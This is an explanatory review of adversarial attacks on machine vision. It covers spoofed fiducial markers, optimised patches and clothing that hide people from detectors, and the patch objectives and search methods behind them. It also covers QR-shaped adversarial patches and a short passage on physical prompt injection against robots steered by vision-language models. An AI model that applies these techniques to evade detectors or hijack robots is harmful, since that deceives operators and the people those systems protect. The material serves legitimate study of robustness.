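# Can QR codes, printed patches and disguises fool machine vision?

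## How machines recognise things, and three ways a printed mark can mislead them

Machine vision is the use of cameras and software to recognise things and work out where they are. People often ask whether wearing a QR code, the square grid of dark and light cells that phones scan to open a menu or make a payment, could confuse a robot. The answer depends on which software processes the camera image. A QR reader will decode the code on a shirt as it would one on a poster. A pedestrian detector has no decoder, so it processes the code only as a black-and-white pattern on cloth. A robot steered by a language model may describe the shirt, and may act on a sentence printed beside the code. Some robots run more than one of these programs, so the same shirt can affect one and not another.

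### Codes printed for machines

The cells of a QR code are called modules, and a standard code has between 21 and 177 of them on each side. Software has to find the grid before it can read the modules, so the code has a large square, called a finder pattern, in three of its four corners. According to the current international standard, ISO/IEC's *QR code bar code symbology specification* (2024), these squares are used to locate the symbol's position, size and inclination. A straight line through the middle of a finder pattern crosses dark, light, dark, light and dark bands whose widths are in the ratio 1:1:3:1:1. Because the nested squares share a centre, the ratio is the same at any angle, and the software can search along rows of pixels without knowing how the code is turned. The Japanese car-parts supplier Denso invented the code in 1994. Its engineers chose the ratio after searching newspapers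 and magazines for one that almost never appears by accident, according to TechSpot's *QR Codes Explained*. The fourth corner has no large square so that the software can tell which way up the code is, according to BGR's *Here's Why QR Codes Have 3 Squares Instead Of 4*.

The reader then corrects for perspective and records each module as a 1 or a 0. It undoes a mask, a regular pattern of inversions that the encoder applied to break up large blank areas, and groups the bits into bytes. Some of those bytes are spares, which the encoder computed from the message by Reed–Solomon coding so that the decoder can reconstruct bytes that dirt or damage has spoiled. The smallest code at the lowest protection level holds 26 bytes, 19 for the message and 7 spare, and the decoder can repair any two wrong ones. The four protection levels, low, medium, quartile and high, restore roughly 7%, 15%, 25% and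 30% of the bytes. *Error correction levels*, from the barcode standards body GS1 UK, suggests the lowest for codes on screens and medium for products in shops. The spare bytes protect only the data, so if a fold in a shirt hides one finder pattern, an ordinary reader will usually fail because it cannot locate the grid, even though the damage is well under the limit.

The reader returns a string of text, often a web address, and the program that called it determines how that text is used. Error correction repairs accidental damage but doesn't detect forgery, so a new code containing a false address passes every check.

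Robots that use printed codes to navigate or handle objects commonly rely on fiducial markers, which are simpler than QR codes. According to Olson's *AprilTag*, which describes one widely used family of these markers, a person scanning a QR code usually lines up the camera, at fairly high resolution, and gets hundreds of bytes. A fiducial marker holds perhaps 12 bits, but software has to find it without help when it is small, badly lit or in the corner of a cluttered picture. Olson's markers therefore need only about 49 to 100 cells in all, while the alignment marks of a QR code alone take up about 268.

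Garrido and Panov's *Detection of ArUco Markers*, part of the manual for the free vision library OpenCV, describes how software reads another common family of markers. The software separates dark from light, traces outlines and keeps those that are roughly square. It flattens each candidate to remove perspective, divides it into cells, and counts black and white pixels to decide each bit. Then it compares the bits with a dictionary, the list of markers in use. A match gives the marker's identity number, which is its place in the list, and the software rejects everything else. One standard dictionary has 250 markers of 36 bits each. A random grid of 36 bits has about one chance in 69 million of exactly matching one of them in any of its four rotations, though a false match becomes more likely if the software tolerates a few wrong bits. A QR code on a shirt may well supply some square outlines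 to a detector of this kind, but the software rejects them because their bits don't match any marker in the dictionary.

Software locates a marker from its four corners. Given the marker's true size and the camera's calibration, it calculates the distance and tilt that would put the corners where they appear in the image. *Tutorial* (2026), a guide to steering small wheeled robots in formation, takes each robot's heading from the line between the midpoints of the marker's bottom and top edges. A drone can also use markers to locate itself. The software in *Indoor Localization for Quadrotors using Invisible Projected Tags* (2022) looks up each tag's number in a stored map and computes the drone's position from the tag's known position.

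A marker can mislead a machine even when nobody intends it to. Wakiuchi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026) point out in *quARtet Marker* that a flat tag gives its least reliable tilt reading when the camera faces it squarely, which is also when it is easiest to detect. In that view, their single flat tag gave a mean error of 2.18 degrees, and four tilted tags in the same space reduced it to under half a degree. A wrong size setting can also cause errors. The software described in Universal Robots' *AprilTag*, a manual page for a commercial robot arm, is set for tags 30 millimetres wide by default. A 60-millimetre copy two metres away fills as many pixels as a 30-millimetre tag at one metre, so the software would calculate half its real distance.

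### Networks trained on pictures

A neural network, by contrast, receives an image as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue, and passes them through many layers. The simplest case is a classifier, which gives the whole image one label. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a simple curve or cut-off to the totals. Engineers train the network by running many labelled images through it and adjusting the weights until the outputs match the labels. After training, early layers respond to edges and simple textures, and later ones to combinations such as fur or wheels. The last layer produces one score *z* per label, and a formula called softmax converts the scores to shares that add up to one, with label *i* getting e^*z*ᵢ divided by the sum of e^*z* over all labels. Scores of 4, 2 and 1 for "bus", "lorry" and "tent" become about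 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the program reports a bus.

Every part of the picture, including a QR code, contributes to every score. The process doesn't look patterns up in a dictionary or reject invalid ones. An ordinary classifier also has to choose a label from its list, so it gives one even to a picture of something outside the list.

An object detector locates objects as well as naming them. Faster R-CNN, a well-known design, does this in two stages. It proposes regions that might hold an object, then assigns a class to each (*Connecting the Dots*, 2020). Models of the YOLO family produce boxes and labels in a single pass. Both designs first produce a long list of candidate boxes, each with a label and a confidence score, and many of the boxes overlap on the same person. The software discards boxes that score below a threshold and usually thins out the near-duplicates.

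The operator chooses the threshold, which can determine whether a pattern works. In one image from *InvisibiliTee* (2022), a study of a patterned T-shirt, the pattern lowered the detector's confidence that a person was present from 0.86 to 0.64. The threshold was 0.5, so the detector still marked the person and the shirt failed. It would have worked at a threshold of 0.7. Operators can't simply set the threshold very low, because that causes more false alarms.

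Detectors are harder to fool than classifiers. Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017), in *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, attribute this to context, because a detector processes the entire scene, including an object's position and orientation. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning*, adds that the attacker has to fool the classification in many boxes of different sizes. The detector still detects a person if even one box on them is classified correctly.

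A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text together and answers in text. In a typical design, one network cuts the image into small squares and turns each into a list of numbers in the format that a language model uses for pieces of words. The language model then generates its answer piece by piece from a sequence containing the image, the user's question and the developer's instructions. A developer can use such a model to control a robot by asking it for commands such as "turn left" and passing them to the motors. Training on documents and captioned photographs teaches VLMs to read signs and labels. The words on a cardboard sign therefore enter the same sequence as the operator's words, and the basic design has no firm barrier between the two. A QR code contains no legible words. Recognising it as a QR code is a different task from decoding it, and a robot maker who wants the contents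 can add an ordinary QR reader.

### As data, as texture, as words

A printed mark can thus mislead a machine as data, as texture or as words.

When the mark works as data, the decoder reads it correctly and the mistake is acting on the result. Suppose somebody copies the marker from a warehouse loading bay and tapes the copy up in a corridor. A robot that passes it will decode the right number, look up the loading bay's location and miscalculate its own position. A copied or false code like this is called a spoofed marker. Making one takes no knowledge of neural networks, and the University of Michigan's *AprilTag* page offers tag images that anyone can print on an ordinary printer. Olson mentions robots that take orders such as "follow me" or "wait here" from cards that people hold up. Unless the robot also identifies the person, a stranger with the right card can give the same orders.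 A spoofed marker works only if the robot runs a reader for that type of code and its software ties the code to some action.

A printed mark can act as texture, disrupting the calculations of a neural network that doesn't decode codes at all. An adversarial patch is a visible pattern that an attacker computes by repeatedly adjusting its colours until a model makes a mistake. Adversarial clothing extends the pattern over a garment so that it works from many angles. A web address and the rules of a standard determine the layout of an ordinary QR code, which nobody has tuned to fool a detector. The code might still change a detector's score a little, as any busy print might. People often confuse QR codes with adversarial patches, probably because many patches also look like meaningless coloured noise.

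Printed text can mislead a machine through its meaning only if the machine's model can read. Physical prompt injection is the placing of printed text in a scene so that a VLM treats it as an instruction or as fact. A pedestrian detector processes the same sign only as shapes, and an AprilTag reader discards it at the first or second step.

Covering an object can prevent recognition without any special pattern. A person can hide from a camera behind an umbrella, and a driver can miss a stop sign covered by a bag. A patch also covers part of the object, so some of its effect may come from the covering alone. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) tested for this by putting a plain grey patch in the same place. If the grey patch works as well as the computed pattern, the pattern has added nothing. Studies without such a control are hard to interpret. People who deliberately evade face recognition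 often seem to settle for simply covering up. NIST's real-world cases involve masks and wigs, as well as deepfakes and pictures of other people.

### What the attacker wants and knows

An attacker may want to hide an object, have it mislabelled, make the machine detect something that isn't there, or change what a robot does. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) calls the first three aims vanishing, miscategorisation and fabrication, and another survey, *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), has a similar list. These aims can overlap in practice. In one *InvisibiliTee* image, the detector labelled a person as a cake, so a camera that counts people would miss that person.

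Some of these aims are harder to achieve than others. In tests on digital photographs, *ADC* (2021) fooled a detector most often when hiding objects and least often when making it detect objects that weren't there. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) distinguishes untargeted attacks, which cause any wrong label, from targeted ones, which force a particular label. Targeted attacks are harder, as *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) found with traffic signs.

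The usual aim is to change what a robot does, but an error in one camera image doesn't guarantee that. A car may miss a painted-over stop sign in its video and still brake because its map shows a junction. Conversely, a forged "wait here" card stops a robot without causing any recognition error.

The attacker's knowledge of the system matters as much as the aim. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internals and can calculate how each colour change affects its scores. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only observe outputs. NIST divides black-box attacks by whether the attacker gets confidence scores or just the final label, and reports that recent methods often need fewer than 1,000 queries. That is a small number for an online service but a large one for a security camera, because a passer-by can't see the camera's scores or labels.

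Such an attacker can compute the pattern on a substitute model and hope that it also fools the target, which is called transfer. Transfer works to some degree because networks trained for the same task tend to draw partly similar boundaries between classes, but the pattern becomes less effective. Evtimov and colleagues found that stop-sign stickers they had computed for YOLO worked less well on Faster R-CNN, and *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) likewise rates transfer below attacks that query the target directly. Sources label these attacks inconsistently. NIST uses "grey-box" for partial knowledge of the target, while *The Outline of Deception* (2025) applies the term to patterns carried over from a white-box model, and *Adversarial Wear and Tear* classes attacks through substitute models as black-box.

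### Counting success

Most studies sum up their results in an attack success rate (ASR), the share of trials in which the attack has its intended effect. Studies differ in what they count as a trial and as an effect. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* scores a success when the detector draws no box on the person, a partial success when a box covers less than half of the person, and a failure otherwise. The 2024 survey cites work that counts a success only when every box in the image disappears. *ADC* multiplies the rate at which the attack fools the detector by the rate at which it passes a second program's check that the objects in a scene belong together. When the attack altered only the target object, it fooled the detector in 88.63% of hiding attempts and passed the check in 89.33%, so its success rate could be reported as either 88.63% or, using the product, about 79%.

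The unit of counting can make a far larger difference. In an invented example, a woman in a patterned shirt walks past a camera ten times, and the camera records 100 frames each time. On nine of the walks, the detector finds her in 10 frames and misses her in 90. On the tenth, it misses her in every frame.

| What counts as a success | Successes | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| A frame in which the detector misses her | 910 of 1,000 | 91% |
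| A walk on which the detector never finds her | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| A walk on which it finds her in fewer than 15 frames | 10 of 10 | 100% |

The middle row applies to a guard whose alarm sounds at a single detection, and the last row to one whose alarm waits for 15. The correct count depends on what the system does with its detections. For an attack that makes a false object appear, the per-frame ASR instead understates the attack's success. If a phantom pedestrian appears in 5 of the 100 frames in each drive, the per-frame ASR is 5%, but the attack succeeds on every drive if one frame is enough to trigger the brakes.

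The count should also include a control. If the detector misses this woman in 300 of 1,000 frames when she wears a plain shirt, the pattern accounts for 61 of the 91 percentage points.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can explain why a small change in a network's input can change its output a lot. For some defences, it is also possible to prove that no patch up to a given size will change certain outputs. But theory can't predict how a particular print will look in use, for example on a wet jacket at dusk.

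*The Outline of Deception* breaks a physical attack into four steps: computing the pattern, manufacturing it, capturing it with a camera, and attacking the model. Image experiments skip the manufacturing and the camera. They are cheap and exact, and researchers can repeat them on thousands of pictures with proper controls, so they are the best way to compare patterns. A high ASR in these experiments is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because it doesn't include losses from printing, folds, distance and lighting. Physical trials include those losses, but they usually involve only a handful of people, places and models, and researchers often test a model that they chose and could inspect.

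Tests on commercial products measure the whole machine, including its tracking, other sensors and rules for acting. Researchers therefore often can't tell which part resisted the attack or failed, and the next software update may change the result. Reports from public use show what people attempt outside laboratories, but seldom give the total needed to calculate a rate. NIST recounts that the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020, a figure that excludes any attempts it didn't detect.

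Tests of defences are the easiest to overrate. A filter that removes every known patch has been tested only against attackers who didn't know about it. NIST says that past defences seemed to work against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. It asks for tests with adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the defence and designs the pattern to get past it.

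## The mathematics of a pattern that misleads a neural network

A patch on a shirt may fill only a few per cent of a camera image and still change a network's answer for the whole image. A hypothetical detector shows how this can happen. It divides the picture of a person into 100 cells and finds 0.08 units of evidence for "person" in each, for a total of 8. It reports a person when the total is above 5. If the person wears an ordinary print that covers five cells and gives no evidence either way, the total drops to 7.6, and the detector still reports a person. The print would have to cover at least 38 cells to hide the person by covering alone.

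An attacker can do better by computing a print that counts as evidence against "person". If each of the five cells contributes minus 0.8, the print subtracts 4 from the 7.6 that the rest of the picture supplies, leaving 3.6, and the detector misses the person. Five cells can change the total this much because an ordinary cell supplies little evidence and nothing in the sum limits what one cell can contribute.

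### How real networks differ from the sum

At least one real network works much like this. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a classifier called BagNet that computes evidence for every label from each small square of a picture separately, then averages the evidence across the squares. With squares 33 pixels wide, the correct label was among BagNet's top five for 87.6% of the test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. BagNet ignores how the squares fit together, so five loose wheels would give it more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a bicycle does. It often identifies the tench, a large fish, by the fingers of the person holding it up.

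Most networks mix the parts of a picture much more. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, measured what a patch does inside ResNet-50, a widely used classifier. With a computed patch covering 3% of the pixels, the network mislabelled 99.9% of 5,000 ImageNet pictures. This was partly for the same reason as in the invented detector, because ResNet-50 averages evidence from different places and the patch produced extremely large values for a wrong label. Each piece of local evidence also depends on a window of the image 483 pixels wide. The network commonly receives images only 224 pixels wide, so a small patch falls inside most of the windows wherever it is.

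*DetectorGuard* (2021) gives a formula for the most windows in a row that a patch can affect. The limit is (*p* + *r* − 1)/*s*, rounded up, where the patch is *p* pixels wide, the windows are *r* pixels wide and neighbouring windows are *s* pixels apart. A 32-pixel patch can affect up to 6 windows in a row if they are 17 pixels wide and 8 apart. For windows 483 pixels wide and 32 apart, the limit is 17, but a 224-pixel image has only 7 such windows across, so the patch could affect all of them. Some defences use small windows so that they can prove a limit on a patch's effect. A window that contains the patch doesn't always give a wrong answer, because the answer depends far more on the window's centre than on its edges. In the ImageNet test by Xiang and colleagues, the share of wrong local predictions rose from 59.9% to 84.4%.

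The parts of a picture can also change each other's meaning, which a plain sum doesn't allow. Brendel and Bethge compared the effect of blanking out several squares together with the sum of the effects of blanking out each one alone. In BagNet the two are equal by design. They were nearly equal in VGG-16, an older network, when the squares were more than 30 pixels apart, but less so in deeper and more accurate networks.

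Transformers, the design behind most vision-language models, depart furthest from the sum. A transformer calculates how much weight each piece of the picture should give to every other. It compares a list of numbers from one piece, its query, with a list from the other, its key, and puts the results through softmax, which makes the weights add up to one. A key that matches every query very closely therefore takes almost all the weight away from the rest of the picture. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, computed patches that produce such a key, with full access to the models. Patches covering 0.5% of the image reduced one transformer's accuracy on ImageNet to 0%. They also cut the average precision of DETR, a transformer-based object detector, to below 3%. Average precision combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right,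 and a perfect detector scores 100%.

### The patch objective

To compute a pattern, an attacker needs a number to push up or down. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, wanted a sticker that would make a classifier report a chosen label, such as "toaster", in any scene. They searched for the pattern

*p̂* = arg maxₚ E[ log Pr( *ŷ* | *A*(*p*, *x*, *l*, *t*) ) ], with *x* ∼ *X*, *l* ∼ *L*, *t* ∼ *T*

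| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *p* | the colours of the patch, which the search may change |
| *p̂* | the best patch found |
| arg maxₚ | "the *p* that makes what follows as large as possible" |
| *x*, *X* | a photograph, and the collection it comes from |
| *l*, *L* | the patch's position, and the range of possible positions |
| *t*, *T* | a rotation and change of scale, and the range of these |
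| *A*(*p*, *x*, *l*, *t*) | photograph *x* after the program has transformed the patch by *t* and pasted it in at *l* |
| *ŷ* | the label that the attacker wants |
| Pr(*ŷ* \| …) | the probability that the classifier gives that label for the altered photograph |
| ∼ | "drawn at random from" |
| E | the average over all these random draws |

The logarithm penalises failures heavily. A probability of 0.9 for "toaster" contributes about −0.1 to the average, and a probability of 0.01 contributes −4.6. A patch that works perfectly in some photographs and not at all in others therefore gets a poor score. Because the average covers many photographs, the patch doesn't depend on any particular background, and the attacker can print it without knowing where people will use it.

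In one demonstration, VGG-16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed sticker beside the banana, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. As a control, Brown and colleagues pasted an ordinary picture of a toaster into test photographs, and it was much less effective than the computed patches. They suggest that a classifier trained to give one label per picture learns to detect the most noticeable item, and that the patch is more noticeable to the network than any real object. The control result fits this explanation, but they didn't test it separately.

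### Why a printed object needs many views

Earlier attacks adjusted the pixels of one fixed image. A camera never records exactly the same image twice, so the patterns often stopped working after a slight turn or a change of light. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) addressed this with expectation over transformation (EOT), the method that Brown's group adapted. "Expectation" means average, and the transformations are changes that might occur between the pattern and the network, such as rotation, distance, lighting and camera noise. The attacker chooses a range of these and maximises the pattern's average success across it.

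In an invented example, two patterns are each viewed from three angles. Pattern A gives the wanted label a probability of 0.99 from the front and 0.01 from each side. Pattern B gives it 0.6 from all three angles. An attacker who tested only the front view would choose A. EOT selects B because the average natural logarithm of its probabilities is higher, at about −0.5 compared with −3.1 for A. B is more useful on something that moves.

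Because a program can't average over every possible view, it draws a fresh random sample at each step of the search, calculates how each colour should change for those views, and averages the results. For solid objects, Athalye's group included a computer model of the object in the transformations, so the program could draw the object's surface from any side. They also subtracted a penalty for visible change, because they wanted their turtle to still look like a turtle. A patch doesn't need this penalty because it doesn't have to look like any particular thing.

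Athalye and colleagues then 3D-printed a patterned turtle and baseball and photographed each 100 times from many angles. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and gave another wrong label in 16. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59. It always labelled unaltered copies correctly, so the pattern caused the errors, but the test covered only one classifier, which the researchers could inspect. They also found that a pattern that must work across a wider range of views generally requires a larger change to the object. A pattern for a walking person in loose clothing is therefore harder to find than one for a flat sticker, and averaging does not make the pattern reliable under folds or shadows outside the range that the attacker chose.

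### Changing the objective for a detector

To hide a person from an object detector, the attacker has to get every candidate box on them below the threshold. If box *i* has the score *sᵢ*, one way is to lower the highest score:

minimise over *p*: E[ maxᵢ *sᵢ*( *A*(*p*, *x*, *l*, *t*) ) ] + β·TV(*p*) + α·NPS(*p*)

Here TV measures the patch's roughness and NPS measures how hard its colours are to print. α and β set the weight of each term relative to the main aim. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) used an objective of this form against YOLOv2, pasting the patch onto photographs of many people during the search.

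YOLOv2 computes one score for whether an object is present and another for whether that object is a person, so a patch can be designed to lower either score or their product. Lowering the object score worked best in the test photographs, where the detector found only 26% of the people it had found without a patch. It found 39% when the patch was designed to lower the product, 78% when it was designed to lower the person score alone, and 87% when the patch was random noise. Lowering the person score works less well partly because the search tends to produce a patch that makes the detector classify the person as something else. One patch designed to lower the product came to look like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one.

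*Making an Invisibility Cloak* describes an objective that combines the scores of all the boxes. It adds 1 to each score, replaces any negative result with zero, squares the results and sums them. In that study, a positive score means that the detector has found something. Scores of 2, 0 and −3 would contribute 9, 1 and 0, so reducing the sum mostly means lowering the highest scores, and boxes that already score −1 or less add nothing to it.

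With a suitable objective, a patch can hide objects it doesn't touch. Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, designed a patch to raise the detector's total error over every object in the picture. Placed at random positions, it lowered YOLOv3's mean average precision, the average over all types of object, from 40.9% to 7.2%. An older objective, which rewarded detections of the patch itself, lowered it only to 26.8%, because the detector could report the patch and still find everything else. A printed version worked on a live webcam but had less effect on distant objects.

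The terms for smoothness and printing come from *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016), which describes patterned spectacle frames computed to defeat face recognition. Changing every pixel of a face worked in all the digital attempts, with an average change of only 1.7 per pixel. Printing and scanning alone introduced an average error of 22.9, which would have overwhelmed such small changes.

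Total variation (TV) compares each pixel with the one below it and the one beside it. It squares the two differences, adds them, takes the square root and sums the results over the patch. A pixel that differs from these neighbours by 0.3 and 0.4 adds 0.5 to the total. Penalising TV pushes the search towards larger areas of gradually changing colour, which is useful because cameras tend to lose abrupt differences between adjacent pixels.

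The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours that a screen can show but a printer can't. In Thys's version, it adds up each pixel's distance from the nearest colour on a list of printable ones. Both terms restrict the search, so the resulting pattern is usually less effective on a screen but should keep more of its effect when printed.

### Searching with and without the model's internals

With access to the model's internals, a program can search for a patch much as it would train a network, except that the weights stay fixed and the patch changes. It pastes the current patch into some photographs, runs the network and works backwards through the layers to find the gradient, which shows how the objective would respond to a small change in each colour value. It then moves every value a little in the direction that improves the objective, resets any value outside the range of real colours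 to the nearest limit, and repeats. The search may stop at a patch that no small change improves, even if a better one exists, so researchers sometimes start again from several random patterns.

Many attacks change every input value by the same amount, using only the sign of its gradient to choose the direction. This method comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which argues that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. In a linear sum with weights *wᵢ*, changing each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the total by ε times the sum of all |*wᵢ*|. Thousands of tiny changes then add up, whereas changes in random directions mostly cancel out. The method works well, but the explanation is incomplete. It requires a picture and its altered copy to lie in the same linear region of the network, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural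 Networks* (2019) found that they didn't. The network was also less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions.

The simplest method for an attacker who can't see the network's internals is to change the patch, run the system again and keep the change if the score improves. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels has 7,500 colour values, so testing each one takes 7,500 queries for a single step, while the gradient method gets the same information from one backward pass. Practical searches therefore make fewer and larger choices. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) describes a method that uses reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward, to choose a patch's position and texture. *PatchCleanser* (2021) names PatchAttack as an example of this approach. The search is even harder if the system returns only a label, because most small changes don't alter the label and so give the attacker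 no information.

### Why a pattern can work on a different network

Separately trained networks end up with different weights, so it isn't obvious why a pattern computed on a substitute should also fool the target. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) says there is still no widely accepted explanation of such errors. The leading explanations come mostly from experiments with faint changes to whole pictures, so they may not fully apply to a bold patch.

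According to one explanation, the networks learn the same fragile clues. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that photographs contain patterns that predict the label, but that people don't notice and small changes can reverse. They altered photographs slightly until a network gave each one a randomly chosen label, then recorded that label as correct. The collection looks mislabelled to a person, but a new network trained only on it labelled 63.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among the ten labels. The faint changes must therefore have contained information about the labels.

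Ilyas and colleagues then trained five network designs on a similar collection. Transferred attacks worked most often on the designs that learned most from it. This is what we would expect if the networks relied on the same clues, but five designs are a small sample, and the researchers accept that attacks may have other causes.

A newer explanation concerns how networks store what they learn. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, start from the fact that a network often represents more features, such as "fur" or "wheel", than it has dimensions to keep them apart. Each feature *j* has a direction **v**ⱼ, and some directions have to overlap. If *aⱼ* is the strength of feature *j*, the network's reading of it is

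*aⱼ* + Σ *aᵢ*(**v**ⱼ·**v**ᵢ), summed over all other features *i*

The second part is interference. If two directions of length one are 60 degrees apart, their overlap **v**ⱼ·**v**ᵢ is 0.5, and raising one feature by 1 raises the reading of the other by 0.5. An attacker can combine many of these side effects in a way that ordinary pictures almost never do.

In small artificial networks, attacks transferred from one network to another 5% of the time when the data allowed each network to arrange its features differently, and 98% of the time when the data forced nearly the same arrangement on all of them. In networks with a separate dimension for every class, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. Stevinson and colleagues found matching signs of interference between features in image classifiers, but they conclude only that interference is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, and other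 causes may matter more in a particular network.

Both explanations imply that networks with similar training data should share weaknesses. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), a study of programs that recognise faked images, partly supports this. Transfer depended more on the networks sharing a basic design in one type of attack, and more on shared training in another. A failed transfer may therefore mean only that the attacker chose an unsuitable substitute. The direction of transfer also matters. In *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, a patch computed on YOLOv2 cut a version of Faster R-CNN from 82.2% average precision to 21.5%, but a patch computed on that Faster R-CNN left YOLOv3 at 40.2%.

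Attackers can improve their chances by computing one patch on several networks at once. Brown and colleagues used four networks and tested the result on a fifth. Their printed sticker also had some effect on a phone app that they hadn't used to compute it, but only when the sticker filled a large part of the picture. Attackers can also use a substitute network that has already been trained to resist attacks. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that patterns computed on such networks transfer more widely, apparently because they act on general features of the object rather than small details particular to one network.

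### Why an ordinary QR code is a poor candidate

None of these searches has adjusted the modules of an ordinary QR code to lower a detector's score. A grid of 21 by 21 modules has 2⁴⁴¹ possible black-and-white versions, and the message and the encoding rules determine which one appears. Black and white are easy to print, and the modules are large enough for a camera to pick up. The network will therefore probably receive the pattern clearly, but the pattern has no particular tendency to mislead it.

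Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, calculated how much larger a change in a random direction must be than one in the most damaging direction to change an image's label. If the boundary between the two labels is not too curved, the factor is about √*d*, where *d* is the number of values in the image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the factor is about 390. This doesn't settle whether a QR code could change a label by accident, because QR codes have strong contrast and regular shapes and so differ a lot from random noise.

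Tests with ordinary patches are more direct evidence. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* compared several on digital photographs of people, using YOLOv2:

| Patch on each person | Average precision for people |
|---|---|
| None | 63.6% |
| Random noise | 52.0% |
| Plain grey | 48.0% |
| Part of a Seurat painting | 43.4% |
| Computed on YOLOv2 | 10.7% |

The researchers chose the painting because it looked like their computed patch, but its effect was much weaker. It fooled some other detectors no better than a plain grey patch did. Most of the drop in detection from an ordinary patch therefore seems to come from covering part of the person.

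Covering can still matter when the detector is already close to missing somebody. In the invented detector, a person half hidden behind a parked car might show only 65 cells, for a total of 5.2. A QR code over five of them would lower the total to 4.8, and the detector would miss the person, but a blank square of the same size would have the same effect. For a QR code to do more than cover cells, an attacker would again have to search for an effective pattern, perhaps by generating thousands of codes with different messages and keeping the one that lowers the score most. In *Surreptitious Adversarial Examples through Functioning QR Code*, Chindaudom, Siritanawan and colleagues (2022) instead kept the dark modules fixed and computed the colours around them.

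## Image experiments with ordinary and optimised QR codes

An ordinary QR code probably does little to a network that isn't designed to detect codes, except hide whatever is behind it. There is not much direct evidence for this. Several groups have computed QR-shaped patches that mislead networks, but tests that put an ordinary code in the same place on the same pictures are hard to find.

### Plain codes and other coverings

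Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Unadversarial Examples*, used plain QR codes as a comparison but didn't test them on a neural network. They wanted printed patterns that would help a machine recognise an object, and a QR code that names the object is an obvious alternative. They generated a code for each ImageNet label and pasted the matching code onto every test photograph. Then they added simulated faults such as fog and blur and ran the pictures through Pyzbar, a free code reader. The results, given only as a graph, show how reliably Pyzbar reads codes in degraded pictures, but not whether a code changes a classifier's answer.

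The best evidence therefore comes from tests of other patches that were not optimised to mislead a network. In *Making an Invisibility Cloak* and the study by Thys's group, plain grey or random-noise patches reduced the detection of people far less than the best optimised patches. A QR code has more contrast than a grey square and more regular shapes than noise, so these results are only a rough guide. They suggest that a detector would usually still find a person with an ordinary QR code on their chest.

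An arbitrary pattern can become a strong clue if the network has learned to connect it with a label. Salman and colleagues gave each label its own fixed patch of random noise, pasted the patches onto pictures with those labels, and trained a new classifier on the result. On degraded pictures, this classifier did worse than an ordinary classifier did with patches computed for it. The noise was informative to the new classifier only because the researchers had trained it that way. A pedestrian detector's training photographs may well have included QR codes on posters or packaging, but the detector has not been similarly trained to connect a code with the absence of a person.

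A plain covering can do more harm if someone chooses its position carefully. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) describes attacks on traffic-sign recognition that use one or two plain black or white stickers, placed in the same position on every sign. Because the stickers have no pattern, any effect must come from what they cover and the contrast they add. Someone who wears a shirt with a QR code hasn't searched for a damaging position, and the code's position changes whenever they turn or bend.

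### Codes computed to mislead a classifier

People notice ordinary adversarial patches, so Chindaudom, Siritanawan and colleagues (2020) designed the first QR-shaped one. In *AdversarialQR*, they reasoned that a code that scans would give bystanders an innocent explanation for the patch. The difficulty was keeping the code readable while leaving enough of the patch free for the attack.

Their fuller study from 2022 describes a program that turns text or a web address into a QR code and keeps the dark modules black throughout. The program fills the light areas with random colours, rotates the patch by a random number of quarter-turns and pastes it somewhere in a photograph. It then adjusts the colours to raise the classifier's confidence in a chosen wrong label, using the objective from Brown and colleagues. When the confidence reaches 90%, or after 500 rounds, the program moves on to the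 next photograph with the same patch.

Keeping the dark modules fixed seems to have hindered training only slightly. In a test by Chindaudom and colleagues, the error that the program was trying to reduce fell about as fast for a square QR patch as for a square patch without a code. It fell fastest for a round patch. They suggest that the corners and edges of a square interfere with the rest of the pattern. For the QR patches, a simpler explanation may be size. The round one was 100 pixels across and the square one 74 pixels wide, which gave the attack about 43% more area to use on the round patch.

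#### Making the code scan

The search sometimes turned parts of the light areas black, which made the real dark modules harder for a QR reader to distinguish. The researchers therefore brightened those parts by a fixed amount, τ, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (full brightness). To find the smallest τ that worked, they showed the patches on a computer screen and scanned them with a Samsung Galaxy S10, raising τ after each attempt. The phone could read the round patch once τ reached about 42, and the square one at about 48.

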